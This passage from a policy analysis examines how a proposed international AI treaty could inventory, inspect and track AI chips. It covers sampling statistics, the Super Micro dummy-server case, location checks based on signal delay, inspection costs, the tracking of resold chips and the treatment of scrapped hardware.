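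Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the logs to other buyers. This would be an easy way to begin, because the forms and the legal powers already exist. But the logs are reported only twice a year, while the MIRI draft calls for updates every 90 days. BIS also already struggles to enforce its rules with a small budget and outdated technology. Export rules don't reach chips that never leave the United States, and the logs go to one government, which other parties would have no reason to trust.

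US chip rules also change often. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, then licensed the more powerful H200 for sale there late that year. A treaty that relied on BIS logs for its opening inventory would need its own legal basis for the logs, because otherwise a change in US policy could end them.

### Stockpiling and hiding chips before the cut-off

Negotiating a cut-off takes time, so buyers would see it coming. They would have a reason to stock up first, because under a production halt every chip made before the deadline would count as legal existing stock. At the 2025 rate of sales, each three months of notice would add at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents to that stock. A government that expected to cheat would use the same months to hide chips before anyone had a right to ask about them.

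Setting the cut-off date in the past would reduce the rush to buy chips. If negotiators announced in June that only chips made before January would count as existing stock, buyers would gain nothing by placing orders after the announcement. Companies that had bought chips in good faith between January and June would object, and would probably need compensation. A date in the past would not make chips harder to conceal.

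Scher and colleagues propose that governments start counting chips before the agreement takes effect. Each would track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, focusing on those above 10,000, and would estimate its rivals' stock using satellites, informants and reports from the black market. States could also voluntarily disclose their largest data centres. In one version of the plan, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on the location and capacity of their data centres long before either accepts a limit. Each side could then compare the other's declarations with its own figures.

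Baker similarly argues for starting with a limited system and closing its gaps later, on the grounds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation system covered only research reactors at first and later expanded to every nuclear facility in a country.

Early counting should work well for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that governments are unlikely to have built large secret ones yet, though they may do so as they come to see AI as a strategic asset. If that is right, a baseline taken soon would be far more reliable than one taken in five years. It would provide little information about clusters of a few hundred chips, which an owner could move in a few lorries before inspectors arrived.

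A government that learns of an undeclared cluster from an informant may also be reluctant to report it to the Coalition Technical Body, because doing so could expose the informant. The draft includes confidential channels and whistleblower protections to reduce this risk, but a government might still prefer to protect its source and leave the false declaration unchallenged.

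## Inspecting a declared inventory

Once a party has registered its chips, inspectors must confirm that the chips exist, work and are at their registered locations. No treaty inspectorate does this yet, but the US Commerce Department and at least one server maker have inspected exported AI servers in a buyer's warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald describe how such a visit should be conducted, mainly for export enforcement, though they expect the same methods to help with international AI agreements.

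### From the documents to the final report

A data centre might have registered 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers. Before a visit, its operator would send the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of which server is in which rack, logs of deliveries and shipments, and the names of the staff who will guide them. The inspectors would compare these documents with the register and with each other. If the delivery logs accounted for only 11,800 servers, the inspectors would know before they arrived to ask about the other 700.

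On arrival, the inspectors check the guides' identity papers and then choose which chips to examine. They should not choose earlier, because an operator who knew the selection a week ahead could bring back any of those chips that had been moved elsewhere. The operator also needs to trust the selection. One way to prevent either side from controlling it alone is for each to write down a long secret number. They then reveal both numbers at once and enter the sum into a published program that picks the sample.

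Each pick corresponds to a line in the register, such as the third chip in the sixth server of rack 214. The team opens that server, checks the serial number, tests that the chip works and takes a photograph that records the time and place. They also take screenshots of the operator's own inventory records, which should match what they saw.

These steps test only whether listed chips are present. To find unlisted ones, inspectors also have to pick random positions in the racks and look up any chips they find there in the inventory. The operator has to explain any chip with no entry.

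In the last step, the inspectors reconcile the sample with the register. Suppose that of 300 chips in the sample, 296 match, three have different serial numbers, and one is missing. The operator produces repair tickets showing that the manufacturer replaced the three under warranty, and the inspectors correct the register. The missing chip remains unexplained. If one in 300 chips were missing across the whole site, the total would be about 330, but a sample this small is also consistent with about ten or about 1,800. An unexplained gap should therefore lead to a larger sample or a full count. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the final report lists the serial numbers checked, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up the inspectors recommend.

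### How many chips to check

Checking all 100,000 chips by hand would take months, so inspectors need to know how small a sample they can get away with. If 1% of the chips are missing, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that every check does so shrinks with each further check, so:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of checks. With 300 checks, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, which gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Solving for n gives a convenient rule for 95% detection:

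n ≈ 3 ÷ share missing

If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. The rule overstates the number of checks needed when very few chips are missing, because inspectors never check the same chip twice. The table accounts for this.

| Missing from 100,000 chips | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

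Sampling is therefore very good at exposing large diversions but poor at exposing small ones. How much this matters depends on the training threshold. With 90 days between counts, 129 missing H100s are enough to reach 10²⁴ operations. To have a 95% chance of detecting that diversion from a national stock of one million, inspectors would have to check about 23,000 chips. For a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which would take 129,000 missing chips to reach, 22 checks would give the same chance.

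Inspectors can spread the checks over several visits. Four visits with 75 checks each have the same total chance of finding a 1% gap as one visit with 300, provided the chips stay missing. But each visit has only about an even chance, so inspectors may not find the gap until months later.

The number of servers a team must inspect also depends on how a cheat removes the chips. If someone took one chip from each of 129 servers, a team that opened 285 random servers and looked at all eight chips in each would probably notice. If someone instead took 17 whole servers and left replicas, the team would have to examine about 2,000 of the 12,500 servers to be equally likely to notice, because only 17 would contain evidence.

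These figures assume that inspectors choose chips at random and that every check is accurate. If the operator declares 20 racks off limits for maintenance, all the missing chips may be ones listed in those racks, and no number of checks elsewhere will reveal it. If a check detects a fake chip only half the time, inspectors need twice as many checks. If it never detects one, they could examine all 100,000 chips and find nothing wrong.

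### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege a deception of this kind. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At $30,000 to $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that is roughly 10,000 to 17,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a day.

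Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies, in place of the real ones to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were later in a warehouse that the Commerce Department inspected. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

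Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027 and that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang had not appeared in court by October, and the charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

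If the allegations are right, switching on a single dummy would have exposed the deception, but checking more labels would not have. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered stickers, confirm that the equipment works, and treat the serial number only as a first screen. The stronger test is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key built into it. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A sticker can't produce a signature, and a recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number is new each time.

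A speed test would catch a slower chip declared as an H100. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 at its 16-bit peak needs about 9 milliseconds for this, while the older A100, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, needs at least 28. Inspectors should disconnect the server from the network before the test. Otherwise, a server with no working chip could forward the problems to a real H100 in another country and relay the answers.

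These tests are harder to run in warehouses, which rarely have the power or cooling for AI servers. Inspectors could bring a test bench and plug in a few randomly chosen machines. Even without a test bench, they would have reason to investigate a site that is too small to hold its declared number of chips.

### Checking from a distance

Visits take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald also examine cheaper ways to confirm where chips are. They rate each method as follows:

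| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location check | Novel | High | Not invasive |

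"High" means that smuggling brokers, buyers behind shell companies and well-resourced groups linked to a state would all find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated cheat can evade it. The ratings are the two researchers' untested judgement. The high rating for on-site inspection seems to assume that inspectors do more than read labels.

Remote video relies on fixed cameras that inspectors control. Each camera would hold an identity certificate in its hardware, so that inspectors know which device the video comes from. Each would also be in view of another camera, so that nobody could cover it without being seen. The main worry is that AI could generate convincing live video of a full server hall. Nuclear inspectors have used laser scanners alongside cameras, and placing scanners around the racks would force a cheat to fake both the video and the scanner data at once.

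In a walkthrough, the site's staff carry the camera and the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask to see rack 214, have someone open the sixth server and hold up a handwritten code, and then change direction without warning. Walkthroughs suit sites where inspectors can't install cameras. But the staff still handle the chips, and video alone can't confirm that a chip works. Combining the walkthrough with attestation would partly address this.

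In a random return request, the owner receives a serial number and has 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby office, so no inspector has to travel. Under the American proposal, trained staff at an embassy, consulate or trade office would check that the chip is genuine before sending it back. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from abroad, though a courier could still fly one from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. Requiring an established shipping firm to collect the chip reduces this risk.

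Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres replace broken chips anyway. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, the data centre with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, so a single round of 300 requests would increase removals by two-thirds. The burden would be light only if inspectors drew the 300 from a whole country's stock. In a country with a million chips, 300 requests would equal about 7% of a year's normal replacements, but they would still reveal only gaps of about 1% or more, which is at least 10,000 chips. Return requests therefore suit a search for large diversions, and a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ would also need another method.

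### Locating a chip by the delay in its answer

A chip that can sign messages can also help to reveal where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number and times the signed reply. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

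for every millisecond of round-trip time. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 45. Several landmarks each draw such a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

A slow reply proves much less, because a nearby chip may have a poor connection or its owner may delay the signal. The inspector also has to count the time the chip spends computing its signature as possible travel time, so a 2-millisecond computation widens the circle by 200 kilometres. The fibre figure can understate the distance, since radio signals travel through air about 1.5 times as fast as light travels through glass. A careful inspectorate would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond.

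Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to make a chip seem nearer than it is. A cheater could use private fibre and very fast connections to deceive a system that judges distance by ordinary internet delays. Calculating distance from the physical limit on signal speed would prevent this, but would give larger circles of possible locations. A cheater could also take over a landmark server and report false times. This is a serious danger under a treaty, because the government under inspection may control the building and the network around the landmark. Better timing can't prevent a third method, in which someone extracts a chip's secret key, puts the key in a small device beside the landmark, and moves the chip anywhere.

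The method is cheap and needs no access to the site. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for developing the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. But the method works only when a chip is running and connected, so it can't track chips in transit or in storage. Even a circle 100 kilometres across would cover both Singapore and the data centres across the border in Malaysia. This precision is usually enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not that it is still in the building where the operator registered it.

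### Older chips and the pending American law

Researchers have built a rough version of the delay check for the H100, so at least some of the existing stock could support it through a software update. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own optional version, which will reportedly appear first on the newer Blackwell chips. Delay measurements prove little about chips with no usable key, since any computer could send the reply. Inspectors can still count these chips, test their speed, seal the servers that contain them and film the room.

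A security module added to a server with older chips would identify the server, not the chips, so inspectors would need seals to show that nobody had removed them. Owners may also refuse a software update or reverse it later. Inspectors could visit chips without the update more often, which would give honest owners a reason to accept it. Until owners can retrofit security that withstands attack by a government, which may take years, delay checks on existing chips will work better against smugglers than against governments.

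Nvidia may be closer to a workable chip-tracking system than it has publicly admitted. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says its representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about Foster's account.

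Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed have since agreed to attach it to the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

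The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose from several kinds, including software checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a cheating operator could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the sampling formula, which works only if the operator can't predict the checks.

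The act has a larger gap for existing stock. The committee's text covers exports, re-exports and transfers of chips within a foreign country. On a plain reading, it would not cover an H100 that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2023 until somebody moved or sold it, and it would not cover one that never left the United States at all. The act could fund technology that a treaty would use, but it would not bring the whole stock under inspection.

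### Who should inspect, and at what cost

In American export checks, the inspector could be the government, the exporter, or a government-accredited independent auditor, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. The Super Micro allegations show the danger of relying on the exporter, since the company's own staff audited the warehouse and prosecutors accuse its co-founder. Accredited auditors would be more independent if the inspectorate chose and paid them, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept auditors who answered to the US government.

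Other arrangements could be modelled on past treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) draws on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under one such treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every lorry that left. Treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Those institutions also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

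The three researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a new inspectorate. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. The inspectorate would rely first on continuous monitoring, then visit sites where something looked wrong. It would also visit the largest sites routinely. Unusual computing activity would trigger a special inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

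The percentages are weaker support for this than they first appear. They show what negotiators chose, not which inspectors caught more cheating. Fewer than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties used an institution, and the analysis began at a two-day workshop. Still, the practical argument is sound, since a hundred countries can't all inspect each other. The MIRI draft combines an international body with separate American and Chinese verification. This would let the two rivals check each other without trusting a common staff, and would give other countries findings that neither rival had produced.

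Labour costs look manageable. In the earlier illustration of cluster sizes, about 1,200 sites had more than 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Visiting each site four times a year would mean 4,800 visits, compared with the IAEA's roughly 3,000 verification activities a year. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per chip, a team of four can check 300 chips in 25 hours, so a visit would take about a week with travel and paperwork. At 40 working weeks a year, the inspectorate would need about 480 inspectors. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so salaries would total at most about $62 million a year. Cameras, travel, laboratories and management would add to this, perhaps several times over. Even ten times the salary bill would be about 0.1% of the value of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, if each cost $30,000.

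Recruiting inspectors could be harder than paying for their visits. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the OPCW loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. But most inventory work is opening servers, running standard tests and comparing records, which a trained data-centre technician could do. The inspectorate would need a smaller group of specialists to design the tests and examine suspicious chips, and would have to revise its methods as new chips appeared.

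## Tracking chips that are moved, resold or regrouped

An inspection confirms where chips are on the day of the visit. Afterwards, owners continue to move, sell and reconnect chips, and rent them to new customers. Only some of these changes alter the stock account, but any of them can give someone the computing power for a prohibited training run.

### What each kind of redeployment changes

| Kind | Example | Change in the stock account |
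|---|---|---|
| Move | A company sends 500 H100s from Oslo to its other site in Madrid | A departure from the Oslo and Norwegian accounts, and an arrival in the Madrid and Spanish ones |
| Sale | The company sells 500 H100s to another firm, which leaves them in Oslo | None for the site or the country; a departure from one company's account and an arrival in the other's |
| Regrouping | Three start-ups with 16 H100s each connect them into a cluster of 48 | 48 arrivals with no matching departures, because the register never included the three small sets |
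| Renting | A new customer takes over the use of 500 H100s in Oslo | None |

Under the MIRI draft's definition, a fast enough cable between the start-ups' rooms would turn their three exempt sets into one covered cluster without any chips being moved. If two registered clusters join up, even the totals stay the same, and only the list of connections changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats the search for large, decentralised collections of chips as a basic task of verification, alongside the search for hidden data centres. But it deals with thousands of chips running for months, while 129 H100s are enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days.

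Renting can change who controls a huge amount of computing power without changing the register. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The chips, their address and their owner haven't changed, but the user is now a different AI developer, which could reach 10²⁴ operations on Colossus 1 in under an hour.

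Inspectors can ignore this kind of change if they are enforcing a cap on capacity that applies to owners, but to enforce a limit on training they need to know whose jobs are running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest "compute provisioning audits", in which a cloud company would use its allocation logs and bills to add up the operations it has supplied to each large customer, then report the totals twice a year. A customer could stay under a limit by dividing its work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Reports this infrequent would reveal a prohibited run only after it had finished, but they would show inspectors which customer to question.

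### Notice, approval and custody

The MIRI draft requires a party to notify the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The chips can't leave until the Body approves, and inspectors may watch the move. For a transfer between countries, both governments must agree with the Body on the route, custody arrangements and receipt. In an emergency, such as a flood, a party may move the chips first and report as soon as it can. The Body would normally approve sales between parties, but not sales to countries outside the agreement.

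The Body may also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held a chip and where at each step. For a shipment of 1,000 H100s in 125 servers, inspectors might check the serial numbers during loading, seal the lorries and record the seal numbers. The driver, the warehouse and the recipient would each sign for the load, and a second team would check the seals and serial numbers on arrival.

The record needs a deadline for arrival, because chips that never arrive may already be running somewhere else. A missing shipment of 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, and one of 10,000 would need 28 hours. Inspectors could spend a day or two asking why the smaller shipment was late, but they would have to start looking for the larger one immediately. Splitting large shipments into several loads would reduce the risk from a single theft.

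The notice rule is too broad in that it treats returning a faulty chip to the manufacturer as a transfer. The data centre with 100,000 chips in the earlier example would replace about 450 a year, or more than one a day. Separate notices for each would create too much paperwork for the Body, so a standing approval for warranty returns would make sense.

The rule's scope is also unclear. The text covers "any planned transfer of AI chips", which would include a student selling a single H100, but Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that they chose not to require every small sale to be registered. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rule covers small sales.

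The draft's bans on splitting and rotating chips are meant to protect the 16-chip line. An owner might run 40 H100s in one room and spread them among three rooms before an expected inspection, so that inspectors never see more than 16 together. The draft forbids this, but inspectors can enforce the ban only if they know that the three sets exist, and the register leaves them out. Inspectors may also struggle to judge intent, because a bankrupt company that sells its cluster in small lots to pay creditors splits it in the same way as a company evading the rules. The draft forbids parties to split a cluster "to cause" it to fall below the line, which may or may not cover a sale for money.

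### One chip at two sites

The draft sets no common date for the parties' 90-day register updates. Suppose France updates on 1 March and lists 800 H100s in Lyon. The chips move to Warsaw on 10 March, and Poland lists them in its own update on 20 March. From then until the next French update, due by 30 May, the chips appear in both registers and the combined total is 800 too high.

Chips can also be missing from both registers. If Poland updated its register on 9 March, before the chips arrived, and France on 11 March, after they left, neither register would list them until Poland's next update in June. This error is the more dangerous one, because 800 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. If every party used the same closing date and reported chips in transit separately, neither error would occur.

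Double counting can also hide a loss. If a country loses 800 chips from one site and counts 800 others twice, its total looks correct. If the registers list serial numbers, a simple search of the combined registers finds the 800 duplicates and exposes the shortage.

A government could deliberately have some chips counted twice. It might declare 6,000 H100s at each of two sites but have only 10,000 in all. If inspectors visited the first site on Monday and the second on Thursday, lorries could move 2,000 chips between the visits, and inspectors would count 6,000 at each site. Since each site has its own list of serial numbers, someone would have to relabel the moved chips, so a third of the chips at the second site would have false labels. If the chips could prove their identity with a built-in key, inspectors who tested eight at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false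 label.

For older chips without a usable key, separate teams should inspect the two sites on the same morning. If only one team is available, it could seal the loading doors of the first site until it has finished at the second. Inspecting every site in a large country at once would take too many people, so inspectors could instead choose a random group of sites close enough together for chips to be moved between them in a few days, and forbid transfers until the visits are over.

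### From the designer to the last buyer

An H100 typically changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs the chip and sells it to a server maker such as Dell, Lenovo or HPE, which puts eight of them in a server. The server may then go to one of the few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely sell to end users, so they usually sell the server to a reseller, which sells it to the company that will run it. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server maker.

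A custody record can stop identifying individual chips at the second step, when the server maker sells the server. If the invoice gives only the server's serial number, a later owner can swap the chips inside without contradicting any document. The server maker therefore has to record which eight chips went into each server, and later sellers have to pass that list on.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules do not hold Nvidia and the server makers responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless these companies have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. A company can have knowledge without the reseller admitting its plans. A warning sign, such as an order far larger than the buyer's business could need, obliges the seller to ask questions, and the seller may not tell its staff not to ask them. But a careful seller who sees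 no warning sign has met its duty, even if the chips reach a banned customer two sales later.

The foreign reseller is liable too, since US law applies to the goods wherever they go. Enforcing that liability is harder. The US export-control agency, BIS, can impose civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case may need extradition, and tracing the chips requires the records of a foreign company that may no longer exist. Grunewald told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, that imported the chips legally. The firm relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

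The profits can easily pay for a new shell company each time. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs about $400,000 in the United States but sold for about $1.1 million in China in 2026, according to Financial Times interviews with traders (Thubron, *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*).

BIS tried to close one gap with guidance in May 2026. Sellers must consider where the end user's ultimate parent company is based, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. But data centres that may already have received chips without a valid licence do not have to stop using, storing or servicing them for now, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

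Nvidia will now require customers outside the US that rent out AI chips to run software that can report where the chips are for US government audits, according to Eastland. The requirement applies to Nvidia's own customers, so it would bind a second-hand buyer only if the resale contract included it.

A treaty could adopt a simpler rule that keeps a chip on the seller's account until the buyer registers it. The seller would then have a reason to make sure that the buyer exists and that the chips arrive, and the registry would never record a departure without a matching arrival. Honest sellers would object to depending on the buyer's paperwork, so the registry would need to confirm sales within a few days.

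### What owners do with older chips

Operators that install new chips often keep earning money from the old ones. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, has extended contracts for the A100, a 2020 chip, until 2029, according to Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026). Older clusters already have power and cooling and are good enough for much inference work. xAI rented out Colossus 1 while planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

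Rents for old chips have risen. In November 2026 CoreWeave reported that rental prices for A100s, H100s and other chips from those generations had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). That fits its own price list, which it raised by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter (International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026)). Market-wide figures are less certain. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data from Ornn Data in October, and news reports of it give different figures for the rise in H100 rents since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, while the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. According to both, even A100 rents rose.

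Resale prices have also held up. According to Silicon Data's figures in another Russian report, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), an H100 still sold for more than half its launch price after four years, and an A100 for about a quarter. The newer B200 sold for 58% more than at launch. A production halt would probably push prices higher, since existing chips would be the only supply. Higher prices would discourage owners from destroying working chips, but would also make theft and unrecorded sales more profitable.

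There seems to be no public count of used AI chips sold each year, but one listing shows how many can be offered at once. In 2026 Core 4 Solutions, a Minnesota reseller, offered 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million (TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs*). The racks came from a large cloud company that had probably moved to newer hardware, according to Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100*. The listing later closed without a confirmed sale (Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay*).

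The asking price was about $6,200 per A100, including the servers. CoreWeave lists an A100 at about $2.70 an hour, so a buyer who could rent out every chip full-time at that rate would recover the price in a little over three months, before paying for electricity, space and staff. The total asking price was more than twice TechRadar's $28.1 million estimate for the main components, so a patient buyer might have paid much less.

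Each of these racks falls just within the MIRI draft's exemption. It contains 32 A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total, and the draft covers only sets with more than that. A rack is about as fast as ten H100s. Three hundred buyers could therefore take one rack each and register nothing, although the racks together could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eight days. Nvidia's newer systems are harder to break up in this way, because the company now sells mostly complete machines, and its rack of 72 Blackwell chips is a covered cluster by itself.

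### A 10,000-chip cluster sold in lots of eight

Suppose a company replaces a cluster of 10,000 H100s and sells the old cluster's 1,250 servers one at a time. Owners of covered clusters buy 250, and the other 1,000 go to small firms, laboratories and individuals who have no other AI chips. These numbers and the costs below are hypothetical.

| After the sale | MIRI draft's register | Register of every sale |
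|---|---|---|
| 250 servers join covered clusters | 2,000 chips, with locations and serial numbers | The same, with sellers and dates |
| 1,000 servers go to small buyers | Nothing | 8,000 chips, with holders, addresses and serial numbers |
| 17 of those servers later go to one building | Nothing, unless the new cluster's owner declares it | The old addresses, unless the sellers report the change |

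The stock account shows 10,000 chips leaving the seller and only 2,000 arriving anywhere, so inspectors know that 8,000 have fallen below the line. If the Coalition Technical Body applied the notice rule to every lot, it would also know who the first buyers were, but it would lose track of the chips when those buyers resold them without giving notice.

The 17 servers in the last row contain 136 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in 85 days. A cheat could buy them through 17 front companies without any single purchase looking unusual, and they would make up less than 2% of the small lots. A single sale like this one would add 8,000 loose chips, even if Scher and colleagues are right that few will remain when the first inventory closes.

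Registering every sale would let officials search for a shared delivery address or bank account and give inspectors a list of small holdings to visit, though someone could still use false names. If inspectors checked 100 of the 1,000 small buyers each year, they would have about an 83% chance of visiting at least one of the 17 addresses whose servers had gone. But if the visits were spread evenly over the year, the chance of such a visit during the 85-day run would be only about one in three. Checking more often or asking buyers to send in randomly chosen chips would improve the odds.

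The cost would be modest. If recording a sale and checking the buyer's identity took $150 of staff time, the 1,250 sales would cost about $190,000 to register. If the chips resold for half their $30,000 purchase price, they would be worth $150 million, so registration would add a little over 0.1% to their price. The 100 visits might cost another $100,000 a year at $1,000 each. If two million H100s changed hands worldwide each year in lots of eight, registering those sales would cost about $38 million, less than the salaries of the inspectors who visit the large sites.

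Getting people to comply with a chip registry could be harder than paying for it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS set up a central registry of chip owners, but they doubt that all foreign resellers and governments would cooperate. A treaty could oblige its parties to cooperate. Small buyers would still lose some privacy, and those who forgot to report a sale would cause false alarms.

A narrower rule would avoid part of this burden. Any chip that had once been in a covered cluster would stay in the register, however small the cluster it moved to. This would cover all 8,000 chips in the example without affecting people who had only ever owned a few. It would miss a cluster built from chips that had never been in a covered cluster, so governments would still need to watch for large numbers of small purchases.

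## Broken, retired and stored chips

A company could hide a declared chip by falsely reporting it as dead and scrapped. Its records would still match the chips in its racks. Inspectors can visit the new owner of a sold chip, but for a chip reported as scrapped there may be nobody to visit and nothing to count.

Suppose a country has a million H100s and 8,200 of them fail in a year. If their owners report 20,000 failures and inspectors accept the figure, 11,800 working chips drop out of the inspectors' count. Together they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about a day. A much smaller fraud would also work. 129 chips could reach the limit in 90 days, and falsely reporting that many as broken would add only about 6% to the genuine failures in that time, so inspectors would be unlikely to notice them in the failure rate.

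### Counting broken chips as working

Scher and colleagues' draft counts all broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction, which puts the burden of proof on the owner. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight, or salvage or resell its parts without the Body's permission. The draft leaves the methods of destruction to an annex that is not yet written.

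Under this rule, a flooded server would stay in the register after the insurer paid out. If a repair shop later got the server's eight chips running again, the register would already include them.

The rule would affect more people than its drafters may have intended. A recycler with 17 broken H100s would have a covered cluster and need a monitored site. A student who threw away one burnt-out card would break the rule, even if the register had never listed that card.

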